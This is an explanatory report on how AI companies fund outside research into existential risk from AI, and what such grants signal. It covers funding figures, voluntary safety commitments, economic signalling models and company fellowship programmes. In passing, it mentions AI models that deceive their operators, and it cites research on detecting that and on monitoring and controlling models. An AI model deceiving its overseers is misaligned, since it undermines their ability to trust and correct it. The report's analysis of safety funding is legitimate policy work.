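# AI companies' funding of outside research on existential risk, and what it shows about their commitment

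## What companies fund and why it is read as a sign of responsibility

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also fund outside research on how these systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They provide cash grants, fellowships, free computing power and contributions to shared funds, and they usually announce this support. Because it is voluntary, many observers see it as a sign that a company takes the danger seriously, while others see it as inexpensive publicity.

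An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The two main existential worries about AI are that people will lose control of systems whose goals differ from their own, and that someone will use a system to do something terrible, such as making a biological weapon. A developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It makes up much of the research on existential risk, but some of that research has little to do with alignment, such as studies of whether a model can help a novice build a weapon. External research is done by people the developer does not employ, who may work at universities, nonprofits or other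 firms, or independently.

### The vocabulary, and which grants count

Developers rarely use the words "existential risk" in a call for proposals. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who pays for this research, shows how funders' wording differs. Among the philanthropies, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives mostly to reducing "x-risk", and Coefficient Giving writes of "catastrophic risks". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, uses the term "AI resilience", which covers biological defence, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effect on young people. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, refers to "agentic AI safety and security".

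Why companies use milder words such as "safety" is partly guesswork. One reason is surely that the word covers more than one use of the research. A method for catching a model that deceives its operators would help prevent a disaster, but it would also help a bank that wants a trustworthy customer-service agent. Another reason is commercial, since a company has obvious reasons not to describe its own product as a possible cause of extinction in routine documents. Even so, in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

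These labels are too loose to show which grants are relevant, so this report selects grants by the subject of the work. A grant counts if the funder's own description covers ways that advanced AI could escape human control or help cause mass death, or techniques for detecting and preventing either outcome. Alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities qualify. The money or computing power must come from an AI developer, or from a foundation funded by a developer's shares, and must go to a recipient outside the company. Research on bias, privacy, employment or children's wellbeing does not count and appears only as a labelled comparison. Contracts for audits and rewards for reporting bugs do not count either, because the company is buying a service for its own product.

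The rule is generous, since plenty of interpretability research would be worth doing even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. Some programmes, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, also mix subjects that qualify with subjects that don't. Where a funder publishes no breakdown, its total is best read as an upper limit on its funding for existential risk research.

### From one donor to company programmes

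The first large gift came from an individual, Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, ran an open competition and that summer chose 37 research projects to share about $7 million. Musk helped found OpenAI that December, so the gift predates any role he had in running an AI developer. For most of the following eight years, philanthropists were the field's main funders.

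AI developers began funding outside research in an organised way in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In October, the Forum set up the AI Safety Fund with money from the companies and from philanthropists. Manifund lists the fund at "$10 million+". In December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling systems smarter than people, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Each sum was about as large as Musk's personal gift in 2015.

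### Who else pays

Companies still provide the smaller share of the total funding. The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin, as of November 1, 2026. Many are best guesses from public information, and the totals are sums of the bulletin's rows.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
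| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit's own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M | Mixed |
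| Total | about $566M | about $1.85B | |

On these numbers, the OpenAI Foundation accounts for 13 to 14 percent of expected giving in 2026, up from nothing in 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on two statements from June 2026, when the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and planned to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By November it had published no list of the resilience grants. If only the $130 million counts, the share falls to about 7.5 percent. The table excludes NVIDIA's October 2026 commitment of computing power, which the company values at $250 million over five years, and a $5 million fund from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies. Neither is a typical developer, since NVIDIA mainly sells chips and Mercor trains no frontier models. Adding one year of NVIDIA's commitment and all of Mercor's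 fund to the higher estimate brings the industry's share to roughly 16 percent.

The true proportion could fall outside that range. The rows overlap because some funders give to others on the list, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to dangers other than AI. Both problems inflate the total and understate the companies' share. The table also omits the grants, fellowships and credits that developers award directly. Philanthropic and company wealth are also hard to separate, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

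A larger record has the same problem. Manifund launched Trace, a searchable grants database, in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund's listed sources for Trace include the OpenAI Foundation, the tax filings of American nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute, but no developer's own grant programme. Money that a developer awards directly can enter the database only by another route, such as a recipient's disclosure or an estimate. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the subject tags and that some may be wrong. Trace is a poor guide to company giving, which it probably understates, though it is a good guide to philanthropy.

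Governments also fund this research, often jointly with industry. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Nobody has published each backer's contribution, but even if companies had supplied the whole fund in a single year, their share of the 2026 total would rise by less than two percentage points. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control and related problems.

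Outside research on existential risk does not depend on the companies for its survival. Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $160 million to the research organisation Resolution, about sixteen times the AI Safety Fund's founding sum. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes the grant as Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. According to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. At least one of the philanthropies, Astralis, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

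### What the companies have formally promised

The voluntary commitments that companies have signed since 2023 are the closest thing to an agreed list of an AI developer's duties, so they are the place to check whether governments expect a responsible developer to pay for outside research. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) begins with the premise that the companies have "a profound obligation to behave responsibly" and lists eight commitments.

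Seven companies accepted the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The companies committed to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", with interpretability and resistance to misuse given as examples. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, repeats that wording. The companies did not agree to spend a particular sum or to have outsiders do the research, so a company could keep the promise using only its own staff.

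Two other clauses come closer to a promise to fund outside research. The companies promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. This does pay outsiders, but for finding faults in a finished product, and a company can comply by adding its AI systems to a bug-bounty scheme it already runs. The companies also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum appeared within days and its AI Safety Fund within months, so some research money grew out of the same activity, although the commitments did not require it. A separate promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" is narrower than it sounds, since the examples given are bias, discrimination and privacy.

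OpenAI went slightly further in *Moving AI governance forward*, its July 2023 statement on the commitments. It said it would keep investing in research that could inform regulation, such as work on assessing dangerous capabilities, but did not say who would do the research.

The next set of promises addressed extreme risk much more directly. Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the signatories promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

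The companies were vaguer about research. They repeated the line about societal risks, this time without the examples, and promised to "continually invest" in their own ability to assess and reduce risk and to "contribute to" the emerging science of doing so. Either a grant to a university or a published in-house paper would count as a contribution. Each company need only explain how, "if at all", it involves academics, governments and the public in assessing its models.

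### The 2026 Accord

The most recent American text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is narrower still. President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of it signatures, that creates no new regulatory requirements.

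The accord is short enough that news outlets reproduced most of it. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes all four of its "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and give a committee of independent board members oversight of the whole arrangement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes more of the text, including a promise to meet and set common standards. Neither outlet quotes any commitment to fund research, inside the companies or outside them. The quoted passages also contain nothing like the loose 2023 language about advancing safety research.

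Companies will presumably pay outsiders for the third layer. But an auditor answers the client's question of whether the company's existing controls work as intended, while a researcher with a grant can ask whether controls of that type could ever be enough.

The omission may matter even though the Accord is voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could act against companies that break such public promises. If so, a signatory that skipped its audits would run some legal risk, but one that cancelled every outside grant would not have breached the Accord. The Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration that followed in November, seems to omit such grants too. Ten AI companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and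 the terms reported in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* concern independent testing, early warnings, disclosure and shutdown.

Signing the Accord and funding research are separate in practice too. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing. Yet Microsoft is among the backers of the Alignment Project. NVIDIA did sign, but the gift of computing power it announced two weeks later was for research in Britain that the Accord had not mentioned.

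### Two readings of a grant

Outside research funding is therefore something companies do beyond what they have promised, and that cuts both ways.

On the favourable reading, a grant is evidence of commitment because the company had no obligation to make it. The company gives up cash or scarce computing power for findings that its competitors can use just as freely and that may embarrass it. Managers who thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to do this. The people who run these programmes are also often researchers who worried about the problem long before they joined a company.

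Sceptics also point out that this funding is voluntary, so a company can give a modest sum, choose a topic and time that suit it, and stop when attention moves on. Meanwhile it gets good headlines, a friendlier hearing from regulators and early contact with researchers it may want to hire. Critics use the term "grantwashing" for small, well-publicised grants that improve a company's image without enabling effective research.

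Both readings can be true, since a company's safety team may be sincere while its press office is calculating. How strongly a given payment is evidence of concern depends largely on whether an unconcerned company would also have found it worth making. The facts about the AI Safety Fund support both readings. Four rival companies helped create it when no law required them to, and most of the money reached researchers in 2024 and 2025. But the fund was small for companies of that size, and it was announced at the height of public alarm about AI. By November 2026 it had named no new recipients that year, and Manifund judged that it was winding down.

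## When paying for research is a credible signal

Economists have a standard way, drawn from the study of hiring, to work out whether an unconcerned company would also have made a grant. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer can learn from a candidate's education when every candidate wants to look productive. The answer depends on which candidates would find the education worth getting, and most of the reasoning also applies to companies that pay for research.

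### Spence's model

The employer in the model cannot observe a candidate's "type", meaning how productive the candidate will be. The employer can observe education, which candidates choose and which takes money, time and effort. In Spence's numerical example, a low-productivity worker is worth 1 to the employer and a high-productivity worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the low type 1 and the high type a half. Education does not raise productivity in the example, so it can be useful to the employer only as information.

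Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Extra education that falls short of the threshold or goes past it doesn't raise pay, so each candidate gets either none or exactly y*. A low type gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so skips it if y* is above 1. A high type gets 2 − y*/2 with education, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the high types get educated, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome in which people's choices reveal their types.

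The result depends on education costing the two types different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. People who call a grant a "costly signal" sometimes overlook this condition. A costly signal is an action that conveys information because a less committed sender would find it too expensive to copy. A payment that is equally hard for committed and uncommitted senders to make doesn't qualify, however large it is.

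Even when the costs differ, the types may still behave alike, which economists call pooling. Suppose there are equal numbers of each type, and the employer assumes that anyone without a diploma is a low type. If everyone gets a diploma, they all earn the average, 1.5. Low types will get one as long as it takes less than half a unit of education, because 1.5 minus the cost is still more than the 1 they would earn without it. The employer then learns nothing from the diploma, but candidates still need one to avoid being paid as low types. Spence also saw that education could fail to distinguish the types if it raised productivity enough relative to its cost, because everyone would then get plenty of it.

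For an AI developer, the hidden type is how seriously its leaders take existential risk. The observable action is the grant, and the reward is the trust of regulators, customers and the public. The grant's net cost is lower for a concerned company because it values the research. In Spence's example, a higher education threshold uses up resources without improving the sorting, whereas a larger grant at least buys more research.

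### Why statements carry less

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the opposite case, now known as cheap talk, in which sending a message costs nothing. A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. For example, an adviser might say that a number is high or low without giving the number itself. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the talk can be.

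Statements can be informative even when the speaker loses nothing by making them, but it is hard to learn much from companies' statements about their own sense of responsibility. Concerned and unconcerned companies both want regulators to believe they are concerned, and an unconcerned company can use the same wording as a concerned one. Signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk carried some commercial risk, because it meant telling the public that the company's product might be lethal. But the heads of the three best-known developers all signed it, so it doesn't help an observer tell those companies apart.

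### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies look alike from the outside, and a reputation for responsibility is worth $50 million to each. One is sincere and values each dollar of research at 60 cents, so its net cost is 40 cents per dollar granted. The other is insincere and places no value on the research, so its net cost is the full dollar.

The insincere company will therefore give up to $50 million for the reputation. The sincere company will give up to $125 million, because its net cost is 40 percent of the grant, and 40 percent of $125 million is $50 million. Only a grant between those two figures distinguishes them, since both companies would make a smaller grant and neither would make a larger one. A grant of $7.5 million has a net cost of $3 million to the sincere company and $7.5 million to the insincere one, and both would pay that for a reputation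 worth $50 million. Observers who understood this would give little credit for such a grant, though they might reasonably think worse of a company that refused to make it.

Now suppose the insincere company recovers 30 cents of each dollar, through recruits it meets and results it can use. Its net cost falls to 70 cents, and it will give up to about $71 million. The lower bound of the separating range rises accordingly. The sincere company may well recover the same 30 cents on top of the 60 it already values, in which case its own limit rises to $500 million. Commercial usefulness doesn't have to destroy the signal, then, but it does raise the price of a convincing one. If B is the value of the reputation, r the share that either company recovers and v the value that the sincere company places on each research dollar, a grant G separates the two when

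B / (1 − r) < G < B / (1 − r − v).

Both limits grow in proportion to B. If B were $500 million, perhaps because a good reputation would head off an expensive law, and neither company recovered anything, the range would run from $500 million to $1.25 billion. A sum that was good evidence of commitment when a company was small may therefore not be evidence of it once the company has much more to protect.

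The example also assumes that both companies gain equally from being trusted, which is optimistic. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that simply spending money would work badly, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from reassuring its rivals. Companies could face a milder version of this problem. If strict regulation would hurt the insincere company more, trust might be worth $150 million to it and still $50 million to the sincere one. The insincere company, recovering none of its grant, would then be willing to spend more than the sincere one's limit of $125 million, so no grant of any size would distinguish them.

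Real signals rarely separate sincere companies from insincere ones perfectly. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones would make a certain grant. An observer who initially thought a company equally likely to be sincere or insincere should raise the chance that it is sincere from 50 to 60 percent after seeing it make the grant. The grant is some evidence of sincerity, but much less than the company would claim in a press release.

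The record of the White House commitments shows something like pooling. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had promised. Twelve received credit for advancing AI safety research, but only five for reporting safety evaluations. The research item also counts in-house work, so it doesn't directly test outside funding. Still, an observer trying to rank the companies would learn more from the reporting item, which most of them failed.

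### Evidence from sellers who give to charity

The inequality behind the worked example has been tested on eBay. In *Charity as a substitute for reputation*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012) studied a programme that lets sellers donate between 10 and 100 percent of a sale to charity. In their model, sellers who enjoy giving would also hate to cheat a buyer. A donation then signals honesty if the extra revenue it brings makes donating worthwhile for a seller who enjoys giving, but not for one who cares only about money.

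The economists assembled 22,610 groups of listings from January 2004 to March 2008, with more than 160,000 listings from 5,015 sellers. Within a group, the same seller offered items with the same title and starting price but varied the share going to charity. This largely removes the worry that charitable sellers have better goods.

Among the quarter of sellers with the least customer feedback, a 10 percent donation raised the chance of a sale by 12 percentage points and the price by 4 percent. A 100 percent donation raised the chance by as much as 54 points and the price by 25 percent. For the quarter with the most feedback, the effects were less than a fourth as large. Even for newcomers, the gains were smaller than the donation, so a purely selfish seller had no reason to copy the charitable ones. Sellers who linked more of their listings to charity also drew significantly fewer complaints.

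This is good evidence that giving can work as a signal. Donations helped most where buyers had little else to go on. The large AI developers are more like the sellers with long histories, since people can judge them by how they have tested and released their models. If the pattern carries over, a grant should change opinions of an unknown company more than opinions of OpenAI or Google.

Before eBay tightened its rules, some sellers promised a donation in the listing title without using the official programme, under which eBay itself passed the money on. Nobody could check these promises. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2018), in *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?*, compared the two kinds of listing between March 2005 and May 2006, controlling for the seller, the product category and the starting price. Compared with ordinary listings, those with verified donations were 7 percentage points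 more likely to sell, while those with unverified promises were 13 points less likely to sell.

Most of that penalty came in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when verified and unverified charity listings both multiplied and the sale rate of the unverified ones fell by about 70 percent. At other times the unverified promises made little difference. The few buyers who accepted them after the hurricane paid more than usual. Most buyers had reason to be suspicious, because sellers who made unverified promises had lower quality ratings than those who made verified donations. The nearest parallel in research funding is the difference between a pledge, which is a public promise of future money, and a disbursement, which is money that has reached the recipient.

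Signalling probably doesn't fully explain the eBay premium. In an earlier paper, *Reputation, Altruism, and the Benefits of Seller Charity in an Online Marketplace*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found that charity listings by all sellers, including well-known ones, did better just after Hurricane Katrina. They inferred that buyers also like charity for its own sake. A company's gift could likewise earn it goodwill from people who draw no conclusion about its motives.

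The comparison is weakest on whether observers can find out that they misread the signal. An eBay buyer soon opens the parcel, and Spence's employer eventually sees how well the new worker performs, so both can correct a mistaken belief about what the signal meant. Observers of AI companies get some feedback from incidents and leaks, but the event that would test a company's seriousness about extinction may never come, or may come too late for anyone to learn from it. A mistaken belief about what research grants reveal could therefore last a long time.

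### Four kinds of cost

A company can pay for research in several ways, and when it pays affects what an observer can infer. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted signals about AI by four kinds of cost. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.) The scheme comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which distinguishes costs by whether the sender pays now or later and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

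| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Closest example in research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | One-off grant or endowment |
| Installment | Later | None | Later payments under a multi-year pledge |
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | Public announcement of the pledge |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers some of the cost | Research that pays off only for a careful developer |

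A company cannot get a one-off grant back, whatever it does next. The grant is therefore evidence of what the company valued when it paid, but it gives the company no new reason to behave well afterwards.

A multi-year pledge can signal commitment in two ways. The announcement ties the company's hands, because quietly dropping the programme would damage its reputation if somebody noticed. The payments are a second signal, made in installments. Quek argues that observers will discount installments the sender can escape, unless something else holds it to its promise. A signed contract with a university holds a company to its promise better than a blog post does. Observers may also discount installments just because they lie in the future.

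A company that funds an endowment hands over a lump sum, and the recipient spends it, or the income from it, over many years. If the transfer is irrevocable and the recipient is independent, this is a large sunk cost, and no one has to wonder whether later payments will arrive. A company that keeps control of the recipient's board has given up less than the headline figure. The grants continue even if the donor loses interest, which is excellent for researchers, but a grant made in the tenth year is therefore no evidence of the company's attitude that year.

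Computing credits are harder to classify. A credit to be used within a month is roughly a sunk cost, while one that a laboratory draws on over three years is closer to an installment. It is also unclear how much the credits cost the company. If it has idle machines, it gives up little more than the electricity, but if it is turning customers away, it gives up sales. The list price may be far from either amount.

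A cost is reducible in Quek's sense only if the sender can offset it by keeping its word. None of these four forms naturally meets that condition. Recruits and useful results lower the net cost of a grant, but the company gets them whether or not it later acts responsibly, so they make the signal easier for a less committed company to copy. CSET's examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable AI models. By the same logic, a grant for methods of catching deceptive models might count, because the results are worth more to a developer that goes on to use them.

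Patell and Guest suggest a purer version in which governments would put assets in escrow and forfeit them if they broke a promise of restraint. A developer could do the same with research money, but outside researchers would then be paid only if the developer broke its promise.

Quek tested how people react to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, and learned that its threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

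| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Except with reducible costs, low-cost signals were no more convincing than free ones. They were slightly less convincing on average, though the differences could be due to chance. One reason may be that a small payment draws attention to the larger one the sender chose not to make. Even high installment costs were not clearly more convincing than a free threat, which fits the idea that people discount future payments.

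The experiments' setting was very different from research grants, and they measured what participants believed, not whether those beliefs were right. Participants also knew the full range of possible costs. Someone who reads that a company has given $10 million to safety research usually doesn't know the range of what it could have given, and may be more impressed than Quek's participants were.

### Reasons to pay that need no audience

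A company might fund outside research even if nobody heard about it. The most respectable reason is that safety research is partly a public good, since one developer's published method for controlling a model can help the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each dollar of research is worth 30 cents to each of four companies. No company would spend the dollar alone, because it would lose 70 cents. If the four split the cost, each pays 25 cents and comes out 5 cents ahead.

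Each company would still prefer to let the others pay. If three companies put in 25 cents each, the fourth gets 22.5 cents of benefit for nothing, which beats the 5 cents it would gain by joining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by holding back but all are worse off if they all do. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) cites an argument by Askell and colleagues that well-meaning developers face the same kind of dilemma whenever responsible development costs more than irresponsible development. For research funding, one solution is a pooled fund to which each company contributes only if the others do.

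A company that joins for this reason may take existential risk seriously. Paying to reduce a danger to its own business is evidence that the company believes in the danger, even if it feels no special duty to humanity. The payment is not evidence of that belief if the company wants only the side benefits, such as products that follow instructions more reliably.

A company can fund outside research on existential risk to recruit staff, even if it doesn't believe the risk is real. Experts in alignment are scarce, and a fellowship lets a company watch a young researcher work for a year before making an offer. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of companies' funding this explains, because a fellowship designed to find staff would look much like one designed to solve a problem.

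Funding research can help forestall regulation in two ways. The first is ordinary signalling. Legislators who trust a company may see less need to constrain it, and that benefit belongs in the $50 million of the worked example. The second is through the research itself. If outside laboratories produce a workable test for dangerous capabilities, a government might rely on voluntary testing instead of writing its own rules, whatever it thinks of the companies that paid for the work. A company unconcerned about existential risk could want that outcome as much as a concerned one.

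Knowing that a company had one of these motives doesn't settle what its grant reveals. Spence pointed out that students need not think of themselves as signalling when they get an education, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional. A company could fund research without thinking of its image and still reveal its concern, as long as an unconcerned company would not have thought the research worth paying for.

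### Where the model fits badly

Most real companies presumably care somewhat about both catastrophe and their image, so the value they place on a research dollar may fall anywhere between zero and the 60 cents of the example, not only at those two values. The model still works fairly well across this range. If the reputation is worth $50 million and there is no recovery, a company that grants $100 million must value each research dollar at 50 cents or more, or it would lose by making the grant. A company that grants $60 million must value it at about 17 cents or more. A grant therefore establishes a minimum level of concern, but for any grant below $50 million that minimum is zero, because the reputation alone would justify the grant.

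Funding is harder to interpret when a company is divided, because the company has no single type for an outsider to discover. A safety team may be able to make a modest grant from its own budget, and such a grant is evidence about the team. A commitment large enough to need the board's approval is better evidence about the people who decide when to release a model. Even this evidence goes out of date. Patell and Guest note that the sender's type is fixed in standard signalling models, whereas officials come and go and can change their aims as their power grows. The same is true of executives, so a grant from 2023 may reflect the priorities of people who have since left.

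The signal also works only if observers can see its cost. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), which applies Spence's model to companies' environmental claims, stresses physical actions such as shutting down a coal boiler, which outsiders can verify and a publicity department cannot fake. Research grants are much less transparent, because outsiders see at most the amount, not what the company recovered or what the good publicity was worth to it. Applying the model means comparing the grant with what the company gains from being trusted, a figure nobody publishes. The grant is often compared with the company's revenue instead, which is reasonable if larger companies have more to gain from being trusted.

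Finally, observers see a company do many things besides fund research. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of OpenAI, which published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks when it launched the model in 2023. The document impressed researchers but did less for the company's reputation for safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had already pushed competitors to hurry their own products and shorten their reviews. The report treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product as a more credible signal, since it meant giving up possible revenue. Unlike most research grants, a delay of that kind costs a company most when it cares most about winning the market, which is also when outsiders have most reason to doubt its caution.

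## Grants, fellowships and computing credits awarded by the companies themselves

An AI company that runs its own grant programme decides what the research is about, who does it and often who supervises it. Each decision gives the company a chance to get something back for its money, so a company unconcerned about existential risk could more easily make the same grant. Some companies keep much more control than others, and the announced sum doesn't indicate how much they keep.

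### From the call to the finished paper

The best-known early programme came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's call for proposals, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million from the $10 million that OpenAI had announced with Eric Schmidt.

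OpenAI named the subjects it was most interested in, which were interpretability, scalable oversight (using AI to help people check the work of other AI) and weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor). The list was open-ended, but OpenAI's researchers had published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization as the call came out, so an applicant who wanted good odds had a reason to extend the team's agenda. That is legitimate, since researchers who think they have found a promising approach usually want other people to test it.

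OpenAI also decided who could apply. It wanted newcomers and required no experience in alignment research. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, with half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the research half directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, would control it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, gave the application deadline as February 18, 2024 in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, published on For Our Posterity. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of that date. That is very fast by academic standards and leaves little time for the outside peer review that a public science agency would use.

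Thinking Machines Lab, a developer founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, picks grant winners in its "sole discretion" and may reject an application for any reason, under its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026). In its guide to the programme, *Safety Research Grants*, the company asked applicants for a one-page summary by September 25 and promised to review proposals within a week. It also published its criteria, which were relevance to model safety, feasibility, simplicity and whether any proposed measurements capture what they are supposed to. The criteria help applicants, but outsiders can't check how the company applied them.

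The company decides how closely to follow the work after making an award. OpenAI asked its grantees for a brief email every quarter and invited them to a Slack group and office hours with its researchers. Thinking Machines schedules check-ins for up to six months and lets recipients spend the award only on the approved proposal. It won't pay university overheads, so a university that charges them must waive them or find the money elsewhere.

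OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public, while Thinking Machines requires its written approval before anyone publishes work that uses its materials or mentions the company. OpenAI also said it hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well.

OpenAI had most of its influence over the Fast Grants when it chose the topics and the winners. After receiving a grant, a researcher could work much as if a foundation had paid for it.

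### What became of the Fast Grants

If OpenAI kept to its timetable, first-round applicants had their answers by mid-March 2024. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April. In May the Superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, which then dissolved the team. A student on a one-year fellowship would therefore have done most of the work after the people who commissioned it had left.

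OpenAI does not seem to have run a second round. Its later calls for proposals covered other subjects, such as mental health, or had a different design. Tax records are a better guide than the announcement to how much of the $10 million reached researchers.

It is also unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's, because the announcement gave no breakdown. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, while OpenAI publicised and administered the programme. If the commenter was right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million of the $10 million total.

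The Fast Grants are therefore better evidence about the Superalignment team than about OpenAI. The team members credited on the call plainly cared about the problem, and some of them left over it, including Leike, who said publicly that safety had been losing out to products. OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team five months after announcing the grants is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than the grants were. OpenAI has since tried giving up control of selection. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that the company gave that sum to the Alignment Project in February 2026 and said it would have no influence over which projects won.

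### The OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships

Leike moved to Anthropic, which now quotes him in advertisements for its own fellowship. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer short, full-time placements built around their own researchers. Anthropic started with a pilot for 10 to 15 people in March 2025. OpenAI (2026) opened applications in April for its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027.

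The table compares them with the earlier student fellowship. OpenAI's 2026 rates come from a Brazilian report, Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). Anthropic's rates for the pilot and the current programme come from Anthropic itself. The last row is a calculation that assumes a fellow uses the whole budget.

| | OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship (2024) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | Anthropic Fellows pilot (2025) | Anthropic Fellows (2026) |
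|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 year | Nearly 5 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Pay | $75,000 | $3,850 a week | $2,100 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Computing and research budget | $75,000 | Up to $15,000 a month | About $10,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Total per fellow | $150,000 | About $150,000 | About $115,000 | About $125,000 |

The two companies' 2026 rates are identical, which suggests that they are competing for the same people. OpenAI now spends about as much on a fellow in five months as it once offered a student for a year.

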